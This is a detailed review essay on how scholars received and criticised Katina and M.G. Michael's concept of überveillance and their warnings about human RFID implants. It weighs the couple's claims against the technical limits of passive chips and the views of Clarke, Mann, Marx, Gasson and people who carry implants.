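# Reception and criticism of Katina Michael's überveillance and implant scholarship

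## What Katina Michael and M.G. Michael claimed about implants and surveillance

Katina Michael is an Australian academic who studies the social effects of information technology, especially devices that identify and locate people. Since the mid-2000s she and her husband, M.G. Michael, have warned that electronic surveillance is moving towards the inside of the human body. They call the end point of this trend überveillance. Scholars of privacy and bioethics have taken up the idea, but it is open to the objection that it is speculative, alarmist or too close to the Book of Revelation.

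Katina Michael spent five years as an engineer and network planner at Nortel Networks, a telecommunications manufacturer, before joining the University of Wollongong in New South Wales, according to her CV. She later held a chair at Arizona State University, and edX's *Katina Michael* page lists her as professor of strategy, innovation and technology at the University of Sydney. From 2012 to 2017 she was editor-in-chief of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, where she published several of her pieces on implants. M.G. Michael is a theologian and historian who held an honorary post at Wollongong and has written on the Apocalypse of John and on data protection. According to his profile on bepress, an academic repository, the couple introduced the words "überveillance" and "electrophorus", their name for a person who carries electronic technology in the body, to the privacy and bioethics literature.

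### Who coined the word, and who wrote what

M.G. Michael coined the word "überveillance". In May 2006 he was giving a guest lecture at Wollongong on the consequences of innovation when a student, who was writing an honours project with Katina Michael, asked where all this surveillance was heading. M.G. Michael (2016), in *Introduction*, recalled searching for a single term to cover Big Brother, dataveillance, microchip implants, radio-frequency identification (RFID), satellite positioning, the thirteenth chapter of Revelation and the Übermensch. He was also thinking of Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, who used "technique" for the totality of methods that aim at maximum efficiency. M.G. Michael thought of überveillance as surveillance pursued in the same spirit.

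Katina Michael had become interested in implants in a different way. In *Go "Get Chipped"*, an editorial in her magazine, Michael (2017) traced her interest to a final-year undergraduate project in 1996 on whether governments might implant identifiers in people. Two years later, her employer sponsored an experiment in which Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor at the University of Reading, had a chip put in his arm. After reading about it in the company newspaper, she broadened her doctorate from smart cards in government to automatic identification in general, including chip implants. She was interested in ordinary uses such as banking and telecommunications.

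Katina Michael and M.G. Michael began making their joint argument before the word "überveillance" existed. *Microchipping people* (Michael and Michael, 2005), an article for the Australian magazine Quadrant, discussed "the rise of the electrophorus" more than a year before the lecture. They jointly published the definition of überveillance, the case study of the VeriChip implant and most of the ethical argument. M.G. Michael coined the word and supplied its literary and philosophical background (Ellul, Kafka, Dostoevsky). The biblical material also reflects his training, though it appears in the joint papers too. Katina Michael made some of the plainest statements about control on her own, in later editorials and interviews.

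### How an RFID implant works

The RFID implants that set off this argument are simple devices, sealed in capsules about the size of a grain of rice. They are usually passive, meaning they have no battery. Heffernan, Vetere and Chang (2022), in *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, explain that a reader generates an electromagnetic field that supplies a voltage to the chip, which uses that power to send back an identifying number. A computer then looks the number up in a database. The chip is dormant outside the field, and because its antenna is so small, the reader has to touch the skin or come within a few centimetres of it.

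The VeriChip, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2004 for accessing patients' health records, was an implant of this kind. According to IEEE Spectrum (2007), it drew power from the reader's field and transmitted a 16-digit code repeatedly for as long as the field lasted. The medical history itself was stored in the company's database.

A passive chip cannot by itself report where its carrier is, because it has no power of its own and no means of working out its position. Any location data come from the reader, whose owner knows where it is and when a given chip responded. In Warwick's experiment, an interactive map showed his movements around his department because the university had fitted the corridors with readers. The same chip could not have been used to locate him on the street outside, where there were none. Heffernan and colleagues conclude that insertable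 microchips "cannot be used for tracking", which is right for places without readers but somewhat too strong for a building equipped like Warwick's.

Unlike a passive chip, an active implant has its own power and can transmit. Heffernan and colleagues regard active RFID tags as too large to insert, but they mention one custom-made implant that sent its carrier's body temperature to a smartphone over Bluetooth every five seconds, so transmitting implants are possible, if rare. Much of what the Michaels feared requires either a transmitting implant or a passive chip working with a device outside the body whose location is known.

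### Überveillance in a broad and a narrow sense

In *A Note on Überveillance*, Michael and Michael (2007) defined überveillance as exaggerated, round-the-clock electronic surveillance that is "always on" and "always with you", because in its ultimate form the technology sits inside the body. Their 2010 article *Toward a State of Überveillance* gives a fuller definition, which covers the sum of existing kinds of surveillance, such as cameras, linked databases and biometric passports, together with the deliberate integration of a person's data to track their identity and location continuously and in real time. The ultimate form again involves a device under the skin.

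Katina Michael and M.G. Michael used "überveillance" in two senses and did not always distinguish them. The broad sense is the integration of every system that watches a person into one live picture. Katina Michael used the word this way in the December 2017 issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. She listed social-media intelligence, closed-circuit television, facial recognition, keystroke tracking, listening devices in the home and fitness trackers tied to insurance premiums, and told readers to wait until "all of these are applied together". Few of these need to be inside anyone's body. The narrow sense refers to implants. Three months earlier, in the same magazine, she had written that M.G. Michael's term denoted embedded surveillance devices, and in an interview with Coda Story she called it "Big Brother on the inside looking out". The Macquarie Dictionary, which added the word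 in 2008, also centred its definition on devices in the body.

A person with a smartphone, a fitness band and a face on file could live under überveillance in the broad sense without an implant. Someone with a chip that opens the front door but produces no continuous record would hardly be under überveillance in either sense. Anyone judging whether the Michaels were right must first decide which sense to judge them by. They described the concept as emerging and not yet fully arrived.

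In both senses the idea builds on dataveillance, a term that Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy researcher, introduced in 1988 for the systematic monitoring of people through their personal data. Dataveillance uses separate records of things people do, such as purchases, tax returns and border crossings, which an investigator assembles afterwards. Überveillance adds a continuous stream of data, including the body's location and condition, even when the person does nothing that would ordinarily leave a record. The Michaels held that überveillance could not exist without dataveillance, and the VeriChip supports this, since its sixteen digits mean nothing until somebody matches them to a file.

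### The argument from identification to control

The argument starts with combining three kinds of data: identity from an RFID chip, location from satellite or cellular positioning, and condition, such as temperature or pulse, from sensors. Michael, Michael and Ip (2008), in *Microchip implants for humans as unique identifiers*, knew that the VeriChip stored only a number. They worried about what would follow once someone coupled such chips, which companies promoted purely as identification devices, with cellular networks or GPS. Katina Michael reported in 2017 that Scott Silverman, VeriChip's chief executive, had also raised the possibility of tethering the implant to an electronic bracelet so that rescuers could help people out of a burning building.

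The 2008 paper bases its move from "could be coupled" to "will be" on a one-sentence generalisation about the history of science, that whatever is possible turns out to be inevitable. It offers no separate evidence for this. Katina Michael (2016) later conceded that scholars who study how society shapes technology would label her a technological determinist, someone who thinks technology develops largely on its own and society follows. She replied that piercing the skin for a commercial, non-medical product raised a complexity "we've never before faced". This may well be true, and it is a reason to take implants seriously if they come, but it does little to show that they will.

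People also cannot leave an implant behind as they can a phone or a bracelet. Katina Michael told Coda Story that many of the people she had spoken to in her research wanted to keep technology outside the body, so that they could take it off for a day if they did not want a connection. She said that a person with an embedded device may believe they have switched off while somebody continues to track them remotely. Her point holds for a transmitting implant but not for a passive chip, which can be read only from within a few centimetres.

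VeriChip's privacy policy stated that patients controlled what their database record contained and who could see it. Michael and colleagues answered that control and consent are separate matters, and they asked who would decide for children or people with a mental illness. Katina Michael sorts the reasons for implanting people into control, care and convenience, and later added a "cool factor". She told Coda Story that "the underlying concept is control", whatever the application. She expects the gentler reasons to be used as cover for control, as when an institution tells a prisoner or someone with dementia or schizophrenia that the implant is for their own good.

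A proposal by Silverman gave this part of the argument some support. In May 2006, the same month as the Wollongong lecture, he went on Fox News and proposed chipping immigrants and guest workers so that the government could identify them later. IEEE Spectrum reported the proposal and doubted that a poor worker offered a job in another country could really refuse a chip. It based that doubt on labour conditions and bodily integrity, without relying on the concept of überveillance.

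Finally, implants can be hard to give up. The VeriChip had a cap designed to bond with tissue so that the chip would not drift, which also made it difficult to take out. Michael and colleagues asked what a subscriber who wanted to cancel after twelve months was supposed to do, and whether removal would be painless or even possible. They cited Amal Graafstra, a hobbyist with a chip in each hand, who complained that the VeriChip sat too deep and became ingrained in muscle. He objected to that product, not to implants in general, so the difficulty of physical removal depends a good deal on design. M.G. Michael also expected a division between people who submit to a physical connection, people content with external devices such as smartphones, and people who choose to live off the grid. If employers or hospitals came to expect implants, they would be hard to give up even if they were easy to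 take out.

### Omnipresence without omniscience

The Michaels added to the familiar warning that watchers will know too much, arguing that watchers will also get things wrong. In their 2007 note they argued that being everywhere in the material world does not amount to knowing everything, and they named the dangers as misinformation, misinterpretation and the manipulation of information. A stream of data can show where a person was at a certain minute without showing why, and whoever reads it then fills in the reason.

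In her favourite demonstration, Katina Michael told Coda Story, she gave her students three days of her own GPS records and asked them to work out what she had been doing. The records gave her position, altitude, direction of travel and the time every thirty seconds. Because of GPS errors, they showed her in Kiama, on the New South Wales coast, one day, in Derby in England the next, and then back in Kiama. They also showed her driving an old car at 260 kilometres an hour. She said that none of the students questioned the data, and that they instead asked her how she had managed the trip.

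The story is a classroom anecdote, not a controlled study, and it combines two problems, false measurement and missing context. The trip to Derby was a false measurement. Missing context leads people to misread a correct measurement, as when a phone spends an hour outside a clinic and an analyst infers an illness. The story is better evidence that people defer to a machine's record even when it is absurd. The 2008 paper identifies another source of error, since a clerk's mistake in the VeriChip registry could harm an unconscious patient who cannot correct it.

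None of these errors depends on a device inside the body. The GPS records came from ordinary positioning equipment, and the registry would be just as fallible if the patient wore a bracelet. The misinformation claim is therefore the strongest part of the Michaels' case, since it applies to the broad sense of überveillance and holds even if implants never spread. Their work also presents überveillance as both overwhelmingly powerful and frequently mistaken. The misinformation claim resolves this apparent contradiction, because a system that makes mistakes can still be powerful if the people who act on its output believe it.

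### Regulation, consent and medical implants

The Michaels called for regulation, including a legal ban on implanting anyone without consent. Katina Michael's largest listed research grant, from the Australian Research Council for 2008 to 2012, was on the regulation of location-based services. In her 2016 piece, she argued that non-medical implants raise issues of negligence, consent and human rights, and that nobody should treat them as an ordinary innovation. The couple considered consent necessary but not sufficient. In 2008, Michael and colleagues asked whether an implanted identifier might conflict with privacy law even if its carrier had agreed to it, and whether it is ethical to give even volunteers a device they cannot remove themselves.

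They did not object to all technology in the body. In *The future prospects of embedded microchips in humans as unique identifiers*, Michael and Michael (2013) described fitting a heart pacemaker as a straightforward procedure. They also wrote without alarm about brain pacemakers for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and severe depression, and about chips in artificial knees and hips that help with rehabilitation. They were concerned about implants for control, convenience and care in people who did not need treatment. They still worked with implant enthusiasts, inviting Graafstra to speak at a 2010 symposium on implantable technology and writing a conference paper with him.

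The VeriChip did not fit clearly on either side of the distinction they drew. Its main market was medical, and the 2008 paper acknowledged that it might save the life of a patient who could not speak, but the chip only identified patients and did not treat them. The paper cited MedicAlert, the non-profit emergency information service, which argued that cheaper, non-invasive methods could do the same job.

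## How surveillance scholars and bioethicists used the work

Other scholars encountered überveillance before its broad and narrow senses had been clearly separated. Roger Clarke, whose term "dataveillance" the Michaels had built on, did the most to separate them, but he also collaborated with Katina Michael. The programme for the RNSA workshop on national security, held in Wollongong in October 2007, lists her welcome followed by Clarke's keynote on what überveillance is and what to do about it. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine printed a revised version, *What is Uberveillance?*, in 2010. Clarke wrote an article on phone tracking with Michael in 2013, and his list of publications includes two more papers with her from 2022. His sympathy for the project is therefore weak evidence that it persuaded anyone new. His analysis of the word is more useful because it shows how much of the idea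 applies without implants.

### Clarke's three readings of "über"

M.G. Michael interviewed Clarke for the couple's 2014 book, *Uberveillance and the Social Implications of Microchip Implants*. Clarke (2014) said that an overarching concept had become important because surveillance had taken so many forms and organisations had integrated so many of them. He found three meanings in the prefix "über".

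In the first reading, überveillance covers all of space and time and supports an organisation that sees and even knows everything, at least about some person or object. Clarke called this interpretation apocalyptic but "regrettably, not unrealistic". In the second, "über" means exaggerated or disproportionate, perhaps because the watcher has too weak a justification or watches too broadly. In the third, "über" means "meta" or "master", and somebody consolidates or coordinates information from several streams of surveillance.

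Surveillance can be excessive, omnipresent or consolidated without being all three. A hidden camera in a staff changing room is excessive, though it covers one room and feeds no other system. A tax office that matches its files against bank records is consolidating data, perhaps lawfully and proportionately, without following anyone around. Judging whether surveillance is excessive requires a standard of justification as well as a description of the equipment, while the description is enough to judge the other two.

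None of Clarke's three readings requires a device inside the body. An implant might help with the first, but a dense enough network of cameras and phones could achieve much of the same effect. The readings therefore shift the focus of überveillance from where a device sits to how far surveillance reaches, whether anyone can justify it and who combines the results.

He did this even though he saw implants as a threat. He had predicted calls to chip people in a 1994 paper, long before the Michaels introduced the term "überveillance", and in the interview he said that few threats were as directly intrusive as making implanted computing devices normal. He expected the move from ankle bracelet to implant to be straightforward, with institutions presenting it as the wearer's own choice. He and the Michaels agreed almost entirely on that subject.

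Clarke and the Michaels are harder to reconcile on omniscience. The Michaels had warned that a watcher who is everywhere still does not know everything, whereas Clarke's first reading has an organisation that may be all-knowing. Yet Clarke (2021), in a paper for a geographers' webinar, described most "digital personae", the models of people that organisations build from data, as likely to be partial, substantially wrong and misleading. The two positions are compatible if omniscience is something the organisation aims at or believes it has, but not if it describes what the technology delivers.

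### One word or two

Clarke (2012) had already given überveillance two separate entries in the glossary of surveillance terms in *A Framework for Surveillance Analysis*. Type 1 is surveillance of a feature of a person, or of an artefact very closely associated with them, including one embedded in the body. Type 2 is omnipresent, all-knowing surveillance. He cross-referred the first to "body surveillance" and the second to "omni-surveillance", which raises the question of what the shared name adds. Even type 1 covers more than implants, since an ankle bracelet is also very closely associated with its wearer.

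The framework also sets out seven questions to ask of any surveillance activity: of what, for whom, by whom, why, how, where and when. On the ethics, Clarke referred readers to a 2006 paper by Katina Michael and two colleagues on GPS tracking of people. He was citing her as an authority on location tracking, not on implants.

The fullest application of the concept came a year later in *Location and Tracking of Mobile Devices* (Michael and Clarke, 2013), with Katina Michael as first author. Michael and Clarke stated that the "primary sense" of überveillance is the combination of information from different times and different forms of surveillance, which gives a fuller picture of a person and lets the watcher draw more inferences. They supported this with the long definition from the Michaels' 2010 article. The überveillance that the subtitle describes as stalking the streets operates through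 phones. Implants appear only briefly, as something a few volunteers use for purposes such as getting into buildings.

Michael and Clarke argued that a mobile operator can roughly locate every connected phone, because its network must track which cell a handset is in to direct messages there, and the operator knows where its base stations are. Signal measurements and the phone's own GPS can narrow this down. A shop can track a phone more closely, using a receiver outside the phone's network that picks up distinctive features of its signal, which they called mobile device signatures. The shop can then see how long a customer stands in front of a display. In 2013, marketers were already combining location data with consumer profiles until they could readily influence how a person behaves, a practice Michael and Clarke placed in "the realms of überveillance".

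The article also gives some of the measurements missing from Katina Michael's classroom story about her GPS records. One positioning service advertised accuracy to ten metres, but a test in Sydney found an average error of 63 metres. In Johannesburg, researchers found that phone location could be wrong by 200 to 1,400 metres, which could put somebody in the wrong suburb.

By 2013, Katina Michael had endorsed the broad sense as the main one, but she did not use it consistently. Clarke wavered too. In his 2021 paper he called überveillance a "rich construct" open to several interpretations, and summarised M.G. Michael's usage as surveillance through artefacts implanted in or fixed to a person. He shared the panel with M.G. Michael and Steve Mann, so each could speak for the term he had coined. Clarke also described companies consolidating data from many sources to target advertisements and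 manipulate behaviour, which is close to his third reading of überveillance. He called this the "digital surveillance economy" instead, and cited Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism".

Four years later, in *Digiveillance as a Legitimate IS Research Domain*, Clarke (2025) credited the Michaels with investigating überveillance in depth, "in particular through implanted chips", but gave the coordinated use of several channels of data a separate name, "omni- or supra-veillance". Using two terms is clearer, but it leaves the Michaels' word attached mainly to devices that few people carry, while the integration of ordinary surveillance, where their case is easier to document, goes by a different name.

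Other contributors to the 2007 workshop did less with the concept. The back-cover-style quotations on the proceedings, Michael and Michael's *From Dataveillance to Überveillance and the Realpolitik of the Transparent Society*, come from Clarke; Brian Martin, a social scientist and colleague of the Michaels at Wollongong; a defence researcher; and two authors from the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Only Clarke's contains the word *überveillance*. Martin (2007) wrote about tactics in *Opposing surveillance*, arguing that promoters of surveillance who expect the public to find it unfair will hide what they do, disparage their targets and offer innocent explanations. This account of how surveillance survives opposition would apply to a camera scheme as readily as to an implanted chip.

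### Steve Mann and one-sided watching

Steve Mann, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto who has built wearable cameras for decades, approached the subject from the perspective of the person being watched. He also contributed to the Michaels' 2014 book. In his chapter, *Veillance* (Mann, 2014), he builds on überveillance and calls the research that introduced it "seminal". He criticizes people who run surveillance but forbid anyone to watch back. He calls it hypocrisy when shops put cameras in the ceiling and a "no cameras" sign on the door.

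Mann starts from the French roots of "surveillance", *sur* ("from above") and *veiller* ("to watch"). He drops the prefix to get "veillance", which means watching in general, with no assumption about who has power over whom. Surveillance is then one direction of veillance, and sousveillance, recording by people who are usually watched, is another. The Michaels define überveillance by how continuously and intimately somebody can watch a person. Mann asks whether that person may watch back, and two societies with identical cameras could differ completely on this.

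His reason is partly about evidence, because the police have a conflict of interest when they own the only camera that recorded police wrongdoing. In a position statement in *Seminar 1* later that year, Mann (2014) gave the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police mistakenly shot dead on the Underground in 2005. According to Mann, the police seized four surveillance recordings and said they were blank, although transit officials had already watched them and seen the shooting. A passenger's own camera would have produced a record outside police control.

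Mann's wearable devices are also hard to classify using the distinction the Michaels drew between medical technology and technology for convenience or control. His Digital Eye Glass is a vision aid with a camera in it. Somebody who relies on one cannot obey a "no cameras" sign without giving up the aid, but a rule that treated the device purely as a medical aid would leave out the interests of the people it films.

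In an interview in the same book, Clarke doubted that watching back could do so much. He was answering David Brin, who had called in 1998 for transparency everywhere, including inside the control rooms. Clarke said this would require someone to persuade or force the powerful not to use their power, which he thought "fanciful". The objection is stronger against Brin than against Mann, because opening a police control room requires the consent of the police, while a bystander with a camera can record unless someone stops them. But the people in Mann's own examples do get stopped, so he needs some legal protection for recording, which the powerful would also have to grant.

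Mann ends his abstract by asking whether sousveillance is the answer, or whether centralised dataveillance will turn it into "a corruptible uberveillance authority". If thousands of people wear cameras and one company or agency stores everything they film, watching from below supplies recordings for watching from above. Mann used the Michaels' word for a danger in his own programme, and in its broad sense, because the danger comes from pooling the recordings, whether or not the cameras are implanted.

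### Gary Marx's list

Outside the Michaels' own volumes, the term appears in the work of Gary Marx, an MIT sociologist and one of the founders of modern surveillance studies. *Surveillance Studies* (Marx, 2015), an article for an international encyclopedia of the social sciences, includes a 29-entry table of names that writers have given to the new society and its key aspects, starting with Jeremy Bentham's panopticon. It also lists Clarke's dataveillance and "Ubereveillance", misspelt and credited to Michael and colleagues (2008). Marx called the list representative, "although hardly exhaustive".

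An entry in such a table means that a leading scholar had noticed the term and thought it worth listing, but not that he used it. In his main text, Marx explained sousveillance, with a reference to Mann, as watchful vigilance from below. He discussed implanted chips without using the concept of überveillance, treating them as one of several ways to cross the borders of bodily privacy, along with birth-control devices and the removal of tissue or a bullet.

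He also had reservations about the whole genre. The essays behind these names had drawn attention to real changes, he wrote, but such work, including his own on the "maximum security society", generally did not go beyond broad statements, define surveillance adequately or let anyone compare one kind with another. He proposed breaking the broad names into components, among them a "who are you?" society of contested identities and a "where are you?" society of documented movement. Those two overlap with the identity and location data that the Michaels wanted treated together.

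Marx had made a sharper version of the complaint in 2007, when he wrote that the field had produced "an abundance of nominal (if rarely operationalized) concepts" (quoted in McQuade, 2018, *Windows into the Soul or the Clouded Glass of Surveillance Studies*). To operationalise a concept is to say what an observer would have to find or measure to know that it applies. Marx was criticising surveillance studies in general, when the term überveillance was about a year old, and the passage does not mention the Michaels. McQuade's main criticism of Marx's 2016 book, which the essay reviews, is similarly that Marx built an intricate set of categories and never applied them to an empirical problem.

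The complaint is still a fair test of überveillance, and the concept passes in part. A researcher could check whether monitoring is continuous and in real time, and whether it covers identity, location and bodily condition. But the concept doesn't specify how many data streams must be combined, how often they must update, or whether it counts if the data sit in one company's database and no person ever looks at them. Clarke's seven questions would help to settle these matters. The phone-tracking article makes some use of them, but it sorts the practices and their risks without fixing a point at which ordinary location tracking becomes überveillance.

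### Dictionaries and library searches

Überveillance took about two years to enter the Macquarie Dictionary. Dataveillance, which Clarke first used in a 1986 talk, did not enter Webster's New Millennium Dictionary until 2009 or the Oxford until March 2012, according to Clarke's *Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page*. Dictionaries have different rules for admitting words, and an entry records that people use a word, which may have little to do with whether researchers find it helpful.

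Academics can be slow to take up a term. In July 2025 Clarke searched 18,340 refereed articles in the main electronic library of information systems research, a discipline close to Katina Michael's own. He found "surveillance" in the text of 639 articles and in the titles of only 12. Searching for "dataveillance", a term nearly forty years old, added another 21 articles. He gave no figure for "überveillance", but few readers were likely to come from a discipline with so little writing on surveillance of any kind.

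### The bioethics opinions came first

Early on, bioethics influenced the Michaels rather than the other way round. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued its opinion on information-technology implants in March 2005, fourteen months before M.G. Michael coined the word "überveillance". The group thought that surveillance implants threatened human dignity because states, individuals or groups could use them to gain power over others. It would permit them only if legislators considered them urgently and justifiably necessary in a democratic society and had no less intrusive method available, and it wanted an independent court to approve and monitor each case.

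In 2007, the American Medical Association's ethics council examined doctors' responsibilities when using RFID implants. It accepted that the chips might help identify patients and make their care safer, but considered their efficacy and security unproven. The council advised doctors to tell patients about that uncertainty when asking for consent, and to protect any information the devices stored or gave access to.

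The Michaels relied on both opinions, so the similarity between their demands and those of the two bodies does not show that bioethicists had adopted überveillance. The European group did not need the concept to arrive at legal limits stricter than a consent rule. The Michaels could add the link to the phones, cameras and databases outside the body that would give an implanted number its reach, which was less relevant to an ethics opinion confined to implants. Some bioethicists did later give the idea a hearing, though the speaker was M.G. Michael, who had coined the word. He recorded a talk called "Defining Uberveillance" for Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics in November 2020, and Clarke's 2021 paper refers readers to it.

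## The objections: speculation, alarm and the Book of Revelation

The European and American ethics bodies could ask for limits on implants without predicting how many people would get one. Katina Michael and M.G. Michael did make predictions, which leaves them open to a charge of alarmism, though no critic appears to have accused them of it by name in print. Mark Gasson, a colleague of Kevin Warwick's at Reading who had a chip put in his own hand, came closest in a paper, but he was criticising other people.

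### Gasson's complaint

Gasson (2010), in *Human Enhancement*, wrote that the idea of using RFID to track someone covertly around the clock "betrays a fundamental misunderstanding of the limitations of the technology". In a footnote he called the link between implants and the Book of Revelation "scaremongering", and compared it to the belief that ordinary barcodes contain a hidden 666. The footnote concerns the public reaction to Warwick's 1998 implant, which some people had called the work of the devil. Gasson did not mention the Michaels in either remark, but in the sentence before the first he cited their 2008 book on automatic identification as an overview of the security risks of using RFID to authenticate people.

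Gasson gave the paper at a symposium in Wollongong in June 2010. Katina Michael edited the proceedings and printed his footnote, whether or not the couple took it as an attack. It appears about twenty pages after the end of M.G. Michael's *Demystifying the number of the beast in the book of revelation* (2010).

Gasson's technical objection does apply to some of what M.G. Michael wrote later. In a report on a 2016 United Nations forum on the information society, M.G. Michael said he had spent most of fifteen years investigating chips embedded in bodies "for the purposes of 24/7 tracking, monitoring, and locating humans". He named the company VeriChip as the background to his coinage, but its passive chip could not do any of this. Since 2008 the couple had answered that somebody might combine such a chip with a phone network or GPS. That answer defends a claim about a possible future system,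 but it does not justify implying that the implant can track people round the clock by itself.

Gasson took other dangers seriously. An implant is permanently linked to its carrier, so a compromised one is hard to revoke. He assumed that implants would never become compulsory and that most people would therefore be unaffected. But he thought some patients might receive RFID tags without knowing it, because manufacturers could put them in hip replacements or breast implants to identify faulty products later. He also said researchers had dismissed non-medical implants as improbable ten years earlier, and now had to debate the consequences when people were already starting to adopt the technology. The Michaels had much the same reason for writing about implants before many people had them.

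Gasson's own experiment shows how easily the subject attracts alarming headlines. In March 2009 a surgeon injected a tag with 2,048 bits of rewritable memory into his left hand, and Gasson later put malicious code on it. When the university's building system read the tag, its database ran the code and copied it into the profiles due to be written to every other tag, so other users would probably pick up the virus the next time they used the system. The code also redirected the administrators' web browser. Gasson argued that this made him the first human infected with a computer virus, because people with implants come to regard them as part of their bodies. The security flaw was real, but the virus did nothing to his body in any ordinary sense. Journalists also made mistakes. When Schaffhauser (2010), in *How Secure Is Your Smart Implant?*, asked whether the virus had been on the chip at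 implantation, Gasson said no and blamed poor reporting.

Roger Clarke had faced the charge of alarmism much earlier. He recalled that in 1992 and 1993 a journal editor objected to a passage on implants in one of his papers as alarmist and technically unrealistic, and that he had to argue at length to keep it. The passage, published in 1994, predicted calls to chip people and added that installers might put the chips beside the heart or inside the gums so that uncooperative people could not remove them. Clarke dates the first human implant to 1998, so the editor had underestimated what was feasible. That is a reason to be careful about calling a forecast unrealistic, but it does not make the Michaels' forecasts more likely or support Clarke's suggestion about the gums.

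### What people with implants said

Amal Graafstra, the American hobbyist with a chip in each hand, did not dismiss the fear of surveillance. Slashdot's *Why One Man Got a Guerrilla RFID Implant* (2005) quotes an implant user, apparently Graafstra, who admitted to some "Big Brother paranoia". He said he would rather live in an Orwellian society based on RFID tags than in one based on fingerprints, DNA or facial structure, because tags are easier to opt out of. Katina Michael had compared implants with phones and bracelets, which people can leave at home, but a chip is easier to get rid of than a face. Both comparisons are fair, and Graafstra's becomes more relevant as cameras become able to recognise people.

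The Michaels disagreed with Graafstra but also studied him. Ip, Michael and Michael (2008) interviewed him for *Amal Graafstra The Do-It-Yourselfer RFID Implantee* and concluded, to their surprise, that hobbyists are usually critical of commercial subscription implants and care a lot about consent and being able to opt out. They interviewed only one man, so their conclusion is better evidence about Graafstra than about hobbyists. But they probably would not have published it if they were set on portraying implant users as dupes.

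Graafstra disagrees with the Michaels over the line between medical and non-medical implants. He told Vice that doctors draw a very clear line between restoring an ability and enhancing one, and have issues with enhancement "for whatever reasons". The Michaels drew a similar line, accepting pacemakers but objecting to chips for convenience. The Vice journalist added that talk of Orwellian tagging often ignores how implants could make life easier. In *RFID/NFC Implants for Bitcoin Transactions*, a later interview, Michael let Graafstra promote an implantable platform for identity and payments. He wanted to sell to the general population, beyond the technology community, and complained that companies own people's online identities. He was offering the implant as a way out of corporate control, while she expected it to bring nearly the opposite.

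Kevin Warwick also gave M.G. Michael an interview in 2007, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine recorded in 2017. This shows that he was willing to talk to the couple, but not what he thought of überveillance.

Andreas Sjöström, a technology executive at the consultancy Sogeti, boarded a flight from Stockholm to Paris in January 2016 using a chip in his hand as his boarding pass. But he told Michael (2019), in *Microchipping People Is a "Bad Idea"*, that the technology was impractical, that the systems behind it were not standardised and that "an implant doesn't add any value". He said enthusiasts would declare success if an office copier read the chip on the fifteenth try. If he is right, forecasts of mass implantation would probably be wrong because few people will want implants, regardless of how dangerous they might be.

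Sjöström estimated that about 90 per cent of the reactions he received online, mainly on Facebook and YouTube, were negative and concerned. He took worries about security seriously, but said that people who thought the government would now monitor or control him clearly misunderstood RFID. He thought biology and digital technology would inevitably be integrated, though perhaps more than ten years from now, and wanted ethical principles for this that go beyond existing law.

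Sjöström, who worked in the industry, agreed with Michael that people should not get chipped. His stated reasons were interoperability, practicality, hygiene and easier ways to prove who he is. In the comments that follow the interview, Michael also credited him with her own reason, writing that he believed the benefits were far outweighed by unintended consequences, including "uberveillance". He did not say this in the published interview, which was abridged.

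Her other source was John Halamka, a doctor and hospital chief information officer in Boston who had a VeriChip implanted. In 2006 he and several security experts showed that an attacker could clone the chip. He found his easy to insert but hard to remove, and said in 2009 that the public would never widely accept implantable RFID chips. Halamka supports the Michaels on the risks but contradicts them on how far implants will spread.

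Michael herself objected to academics who call implanted chips "insertables", a term that Heffernan and colleagues also favour. She argued that dentures and contact lenses are insertable because the wearer can take them out, while a chip has to be injected and usually needs someone else to remove it. Her point is sound, because a mild term can mislead readers about an implant as much as an alarming one.

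### Facts and forecasts in the 2010 article

The couple's 2010 article, *Toward a State of Überveillance*, is a good test of the charge because it combines reports of events, possibilities marked by "may" or "could", and forecasts as confident as "almost certainly". A possibility needs only a plausible mechanism to support it, but a forecast also needs reasons to think that people will buy the devices or governments will impose them, and that the law will allow it. A reader who doesn't distinguish these kinds of claim may believe the forecasts because the reported events sound real.

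One of those reported events was a British girl receiving a tracking implant, but the newspaper headline the article cites says only that she was to get one. The error matters because a working tracker inside a child would have been an example of the transmitting implant that the argument depends on. A plan to implant one shows that somebody wanted such a device, but not that anyone had made it work.

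The article also mentions reports of tumours in animals with implanted chips. These are a good reason to monitor people with chips, but they are not enough to estimate the risk to humans, which depends on how alike the species are, how long the chip stays in and how many animals had chips without developing tumours. When Michael returned to health risks in 2019, the veterinary evidence she cited was the American Veterinary Medical Association's 2007 observation that removing a chip from a dog or cat is more invasive than implanting it and can cause complications. This is a more modest warning than one about cancer, and it fits what Halamka said about his own implant.

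The Michaels anticipated the charge of alarmism. In the 2010 article they denied being conspiracy theorists, denied that the outcome was inevitable and welcomed medical implants. They also wrote that the "point of no return" was close. These positions are consistent, because an outcome that people can avoid now may become unavoidable later. But the Michaels did not say what would mark that point, such as a law, a share of the population with implants or an employer's refusal to hire people without one. Without such a marker, the phrase conveys urgency, but nobody can check whether the point has passed.

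Their other statements vary in the same way. In a 2013 interview with Jordan Brown, Katina Michael said that chips would "inevitably perhaps" be injected, which commits her to very little. In the introduction to his 2016 account of the coinage, M.G. Michael wrote that most people in the discussion accepted that an "uberveillance society" would emerge sooner rather than later, though Halamka had publicly said the opposite about implants seven years before. In the report on the UN forum from the same year, Michael first wrote that implants for constant tracking "may well be" where people are headed, and a few paragraphs later that this was no longer a long-term trajectory: "We are here, now." His evidence, a subculture of implant users and dozens of manufacturers, shows that there is a market for chips, but not that anyone uses them to track people constantly.

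Newspapers made the forecasts sound firmer or nearer. In *Big Brother an inside job*, a report in a Wollongong newspaper, Shaw and Michael (2009) wrote that Big Brother "could soon" be tracking readers' every thought and movement. The same sentence gave the academic's estimate that implants would take two or three generations, or at least fifty years, to become commonplace. The headline of *Humans 'will be implanted with microchips'* (Asher, Michael and Michael, 2009) has no "could". Headlines are good evidence of how the public met the idea but poor evidence of what the couple believed, because editors usually write them.

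Some of their academic work was much more restrained. An early paper that Katina Michael co-wrote on RFID implants excluded future possibilities and examined only existing applications. *The social implications of humancentric chip implants*, by Ip, Michael and Michael, presented a fictional scenario of widespread adoption and left readers to decide whether this would harm society or be "just another techno-cultural change".

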